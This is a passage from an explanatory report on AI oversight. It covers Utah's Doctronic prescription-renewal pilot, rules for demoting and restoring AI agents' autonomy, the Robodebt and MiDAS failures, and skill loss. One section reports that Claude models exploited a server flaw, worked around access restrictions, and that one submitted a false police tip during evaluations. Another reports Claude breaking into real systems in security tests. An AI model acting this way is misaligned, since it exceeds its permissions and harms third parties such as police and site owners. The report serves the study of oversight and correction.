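The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion is not strict, because the memo also proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file.

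Before discussing a request, Doctronic must tell the patient who it is, that they are talking to generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the Office. The patient has to acknowledge this. The required disclosures don't include whether a physician will check the renewal, although the patient can ask for a physician at any point. The process then runs as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
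2. The system searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
3. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. It approves the renewal or escalates the case. In phase one, a physician must approve the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

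The system also has to escalate cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Every month Doctronic reports how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient who ends up in an emergency department may never tell Doctronic. Either the Office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which also ends Doctronic's protection.

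### The three phases

The signed agreement sets out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press accounts differ on these numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it at 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes 250 refills followed by a 10% sample, but omits the 1,000 patients for whom physicians must review every case afterwards.

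The signed text bases advancement on the number of patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve the move to phase two.

The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, 250 patients would have been spread over 192 drugs, so physicians might never have seen a renewal for some drugs. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and if those are the groups, it will take 2,250 prescriptions for the whole list to leave phase one.

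A group can still include drugs with very different risks. The blood thinner class includes both aspirin and rivaroxaban, and if most of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, they would provide little evidence about rivaroxaban. The prescriptions may also come from far fewer than 250 people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients return for a second or third drug. If the system misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it could make the same mistake on all of that patient's renewals.

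The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the Office has to decide on any extension. As of December, Utah does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

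For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| System recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| System recommends renewal, neither agrees | 22 |
| System escalates, physician agrees | 193 |
| System escalates, physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

Reports of the results don't give the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, a 91% agreement rate is compatible with a true rate between 84% and 95%. With 1,000, the range would narrow to 89% to 93%.

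The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had reviewed every recommendation and also questioned 9%, with only 3% questioned by both, each would have questioned another 6% that the other accepted. Both would then have accepted only 85% of the recommendations.

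On those assumptions, two physicians would agree 88% of the time. This fits a statement in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That is a reasonable result for a new system, but as with any silent run, matching people's decisions does not show that the decisions are right.

### Doctronic's physicians and the option to approve more

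The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which wants to move to automatic renewals and so benefits from a high agreement rate. This doesn't mean they were dishonest, and they questioned 9% of the recommendations. But they saw the system's recommendation before they decided, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. The Office has started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported.

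An outside physician given the same information as the system could miss the same errors. The reviewers used what the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. The Office's memo explains that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the system and the physician can both approve a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse.

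Physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A good reason to do so is that patients who can't easily renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. The Office wrote that it welcomed caution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Tuning would be harmless if the system released only the 87 overly cautious escalations in every 1,000 requests. If it also released one in ten of the 193 escalations that physicians considered justified, renewals that physicians would have stopped would rise from 22 to about 41 per 1,000.

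Tuning the system also creates a new version. The agreement allows continuous improvement during the pilot but has no rule for restarting the count after a change. TechTarget reported a related concern from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that companies may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

### The Medical Licensing Board's demand

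On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a physician has to consider side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and he often finds that patients' health has changed after six months. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar objection in May.

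The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data, and the Office later set up a working group with the board.

Physician approval was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it is little evidence of whether phase two will be safe. The Office's decision on medical records has the same problem. In May it considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's record, or hold a free video appointment, before the system could renew anything. It recommended instead that Doctronic only encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reasons of those who decline, partly because physicians were already checking every renewal, which will no longer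 be true when approval ends.

The Office's other reasons are stronger. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Ordinary practice is also less than ideal. Busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. But the Office acknowledges that pharmacists may know the patient, and that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, the pilot's main focus.

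The dispute led to changes. The memo recommended removing flecainide and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, recent procedures and other drugs before each refill. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. Those patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. The Office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service denying liability for malpractice.

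### What the record can support

If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the formula for ending approval would put the error rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the physicians catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 2%. Nobody has published a detection rate for Doctronic's reviewers.

The pilot's actual record includes errors. If 3% of recommendations were accepted by neither physician, that is about eight in 250, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.7%. If every question from a first physician counts as an error, the upper limit is about 13%. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because a request for a blood test is much less serious than a dangerous prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months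 into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

The record therefore suggests that the system usually reaches the same decision as Doctronic's physicians when both have the same information, but it can't show that dangerous errors are rare enough for physicians to stop approving renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250. Doctronic's founders hoped to serve tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and 20,000 renewals with that error rate would include about 20 dangerous ones.

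Phase two would provide better evidence. A thousand independent cases without an error would rule out an error rate above 0.3%, again assuming that reviewers catch every error. But a patient may have taken the drug before anyone reviews the case, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. In phase three, a 5% sample of 2,000 monthly renewals would contain 100 cases. If 1% of renewals were wrong, the sample would include none of the wrong ones in about one month in three.

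The agreement also lists measures without setting passing thresholds. For example, it requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the system but sets no minimum. The Office must approve each promotion from phase one, but the public has no standard to check that decision against.

In a better test, independent physicians would review the full medical records of a random sample of patients and decide whether to renew their prescriptions without seeing the system's recommendation. This would show how many errors come from missing information. The state could also insert errors deliberately and measure what share of them the reviewers catch.

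### The pilots added in October 2026

Utah announced three more health pilots in October. They could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will handle renewals, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams to adults who have not had them before. Nolla's task is harder than Doctronic's in one respect, because its system must also diagnose the condition. Its pilot covers only mild or moderate acne and excludes oral drugs.

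ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages for Nolla. A physician first approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system has issued them. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The Office's own outline of its staged reviews differs in some details. Two independent physicians approve each prescription at first, and the final stage uses a monthly sample of at least 10%.

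Under the Office's outline, the system passes if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it never misses a *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. Doctronic's early results would fail the 95% test if only the first physician's view counted, but pass if either physician's approval were enough, so the rule needs to specify how to count disagreements. Even if physicians agreed with the system in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%.

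Utah can waive only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

Under the newer safeguards, a company must also report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but does not specify an event that would automatically restore physician approval.

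## Returning decisions to people

Any organisation that gives an AI system more authority over decisions needs a rule for reducing that authority, as Utah's newer health pilots have. It also needs staff who can still do the work when the decisions are returned to them.

### Signals for demotion

The error rate in the audit sample is the most direct signal that decisions should return to people. Suppose the shop audits 100 automatic refunds a week. If it revoked permission after a single error, a system with a 1% error rate would lose permission in 63% of weeks. With a threshold of four errors a week, the same system would lose permission about once a year, while one whose error rate had risen to 5% would have a 74% chance of losing it in the first week. That chance falls to 35% if auditors catch only 60% of errors.

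Complaints cost nothing to collect but, like appeals, they rarely reveal wrong payments.

The shop can spot trouble before any errors appear by watching for changes in the mix of cases, such as a rise in foreign receipts from 2% to 15% of claims. It can then return decisions on foreign receipts to people and leave the system's role in other claims unchanged.

Reversals on appeal are harder to interpret. Suppose the system refuses 2,000 claims, 40 customers appeal and the shop reverses 20 of the refusals. Half the appeals succeeded, but anywhere from 1% to 99% of all the refusals could be wrong, so a clerk should check a random sample of those that nobody appealed. If a refusal was reversed because the system misread a photograph, the mistake may affect only one customer. But if the refund rule itself is wrong, everyone refused under it is affected, and a single reversal is enough reason to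 suspend the rule.

### Automatic demotion and gradual restoration

Software can demote a system without waiting for a person because an unnecessary demotion wastes some hours of clerks' time, while a late one lets errors continue, some of which may be irreversible. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a design for agents that repeat routine tasks, follows this reasoning. A failed safety check, a lasting disagreement with a parallel test run or a person's decision can each reduce the agent's autonomy without further authorisation, but a person must authorise every promotion.

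Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice design demotes an agent on a skill when people correct too large a share of its work or when the agent is too uncertain about unfamiliar requests. The agent regains its level only after it passes the whole promotion test again and a person reauthorises it. But the correction trigger can fail if reviewers miss most of the errors.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes: the experts have changed how they work, the agent has got worse, or the organisation has changed how it scores quality. If the agent has got worse, the organisation should restore an earlier version and review it more often. If the shop has changed its refund policy, the agent needs new examples. If auditors have changed their scoring, they need to rescore old cases before comparing them with new ones.

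When requests moved to a new topic in Weber and Taneja's small pilot, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. A demotion rule that used only the average could easily have missed the second drop. The pilot did not test demotion.

Rajankar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GATE-DT*, tested automatic demotion in a simulated online retailer. An AI agent proposed actions such as payments and stock changes, and separate software checked whether the data behind each one were recent, consistent and secure. The agent could be at one of four levels:

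- At A3, it acts within set policies.
- At A2, it carries out only low-risk actions that somebody approved in advance.
- At A1, it only makes recommendations.
- At A0, it does nothing by itself.

A serious violation can send the agent straight to A0. Before it can recover, the evidence must be good for a sustained period, the original problem must have ended, and the affected records must be checked again. The agent then regains one level at a time, which keeps it from switching rapidly between levels.

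The software enforced demotions within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a violation, and restored full authority 56 to 118 seconds after the researchers ended the disruption. Under the most severe disruption, 1.9% of the agent's completed actions broke a consistency, security or transaction rule, compared with 8.8% without GATE-DT. Demotion contributed little to this improvement, since the rate was still only 2.5% when the agent stayed at A3 throughout. The rate rose to 8.4% when the researchers removed the gate that permits or vetoes each action. But GATE-DT also held up more legitimate actions, 4.1% compared with 0.9% without it.

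GATE-DT restores an agent's authority by rule, without a person's authorisation. This is reasonable when the problem lies outside the agent and software can confirm that it is gone, as with delayed stock data. It is much riskier when nobody knows why the agent began to make mistakes. After a fault in its refund system, the shop could have clerks approve every refund before payment, then review every refund after payment, then audit only a sample. A person would authorise each step based on new evidence.

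The shop should also confirm that withdrawal works. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which a supervisor acting alone can withdraw autonomy, while granting it takes a joint step by the whole team. But the withdrawal succeeds only if the rule governing the supervisor's own moves allows it, so designers must prove that the rule will always allow withdrawal or build a separate way to revoke autonomy. The shop can test this by withdrawing the permission during a quiet hour and checking that payments stop.

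### A false police tip and 72 days without detection

Demoting an AI system within milliseconds achieves little if nobody notices the fault for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. Some exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and others worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

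Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine or ten days after that, on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

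The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also meant that no detective would read the tip and complain.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might have found nothing wrong.

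Anthropic responded by withdrawing live internet access from all its internal evaluations, and will restore it once the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, although this is weak evidence that they would block new kinds of cases. It says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

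The same delay would be expensive in a system that makes many decisions. If the shop's system started getting 5% of its 300 daily refunds wrong, it would make 1,080 wrong payments in 72 days. An audit that stopped it after one week would limit the wrong payments to about 105.

### Undoing what the system has done

Demotion stops new decisions, but some tasks will be half finished. Suppose the system has closed a customer's account and is about to send the refund when a manager withdraws its permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a *rollback*, which returns the agent to a saved earlier state and runs a compensating action for each effect the agent has already caused. In this example, the compensating action would be to reopen the account. Rollback works only if engineers have built the saved states and compensating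 actions beforehand, and it cannot unsend an email. In GATE-DT, people or software must settle any unresolved or irreversible outcomes before the agent gets its authority back.

The organisation then has to find the decisions that the fault affected, and a first search can easily miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found no further incident of similar or worse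 severity.

The shop should likewise search every decision since the faulty version went live, even if the first complaint came much later. It can do this if it logs which version was used for each decision. The shop should then correct the decisions and pay people without asking them to apply, because someone who never learned of an error will not apply. Repaying the original sum may not be enough, since a person who borrowed money after a wrong refusal has also lost the interest.

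### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual tax records to find overpayments. Officials had previously investigated a mismatch before raising a debt, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department stopped doing this and asked the recipient to explain the mismatch instead. If they didn't supply proof, software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

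Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging the year's income gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits, even though every report was correct. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

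The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The department corrected individual debts after these decisions but kept using averaging. It did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

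Correction took several more years. The government reached a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, and the prime minister apologised that June. Even so, The New Daily (2023) reports that almost 200,000 people had open reviews until the government cancelled them in October 2022, more than seven years after the scheme began. About 73,000 of these people had never known they were under investigation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

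The royal commission reported in July 2023. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commission's main recommendations included stronger accountability in the public service, especially among senior executives. It also called for a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, and for a body to monitor and audit those decisions.

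### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Before then, staff decided whether a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's was fraud. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and could automatically issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

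Claimants found out when the state took their wages or tax refunds, and some of them sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year, about two years after it had started. Its review of the old findings, which it completed in 2017, gave these results, as the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported them:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
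|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 accusations were wrong. The agency refunded about $21 million, but the claimants' lawsuit for damages continued until 2022, when the state agreed to pay another $20 million. Michigan law now forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person acted intentionally.

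### Separating a faulty rule from missing review

Both governments removed human checks, but both also used a faulty rule. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS could make a similar mistake by spreading a quarter's earnings over weeks in which the person had not worked.

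Restoring an approval step helps with a faulty rule only if reviewers have better evidence than the system and the authority to depart from the rule. An official who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the student's debt. To catch the error, the official would have had to obtain the payslips and reject the rule's result.

In Michigan, findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as the automated ones (44% versus 85%), but 44% is still a very high error rate. The gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the staff and the automated system may have handled different kinds of cases.

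An organisation can find out whether the rule or the system is at fault by asking a competent person to apply the written rule to a sample of wrong decisions. If the person reaches the same wrong answers, the rule is at fault, and the organisation should stop using it until it has a better one. If the person gets the cases right, the system is applying a sound rule badly, and human review can protect people while engineers fix the system.

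### Keeping enough staff and current procedures

If clerks had to take over the shop's 300 small refund claims a day, at three minutes each, they would need 15 hours a day. If the shop has kept only one clerk, who works seven hours a day, the backlog would grow by 160 claims a day. Before it promotes the system, the shop should decide who would help, which claims could wait and how long customers would accept a delay. Otherwise, a manager may leave a faulty system running to avoid the backlog.

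Written procedures also go out of date. If managers record changes in refund policy only in the system's instructions, clerks will have an outdated manual when they resume handling refunds. One shared document for people and software avoids this. The shop can also run one class of refunds by hand for a day each quarter, which would reveal practical problems such as expired payment log-ins.

### Loss of skill

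A full team with a current manual may still have lost some of its skill. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video, but doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

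| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. But this was an observational study in which nobody assigned some doctors to work with AI and others without it, so another change at the same time could explain the result.

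Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill within three months. The last row of the table supports these doubts. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, but doctors who used it here found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced. This suggests that patients or working conditions had also changed.

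If the fall was a loss of skill, it is discouraging for anyone who relies on manual practice to maintain skills, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. That is far more practice than most organisations would pay for.

Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even where they had seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

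People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment published by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show what happens to experts over years. It is still a reason to have new clerks decide claims by hand before they review the system's drafts.

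If clerks are like Casner's pilots, they will remember how to send a refund and need practice mainly in judging claims. Manual sessions should include difficult claims and the original evidence, with no draft on the screen. Clerks should find out afterwards which claims they got wrong. The shop can check whether this helps by giving a randomly chosen half of its clerks one manual day a week for six months, then testing all of them, without AI, on the same set of claims.
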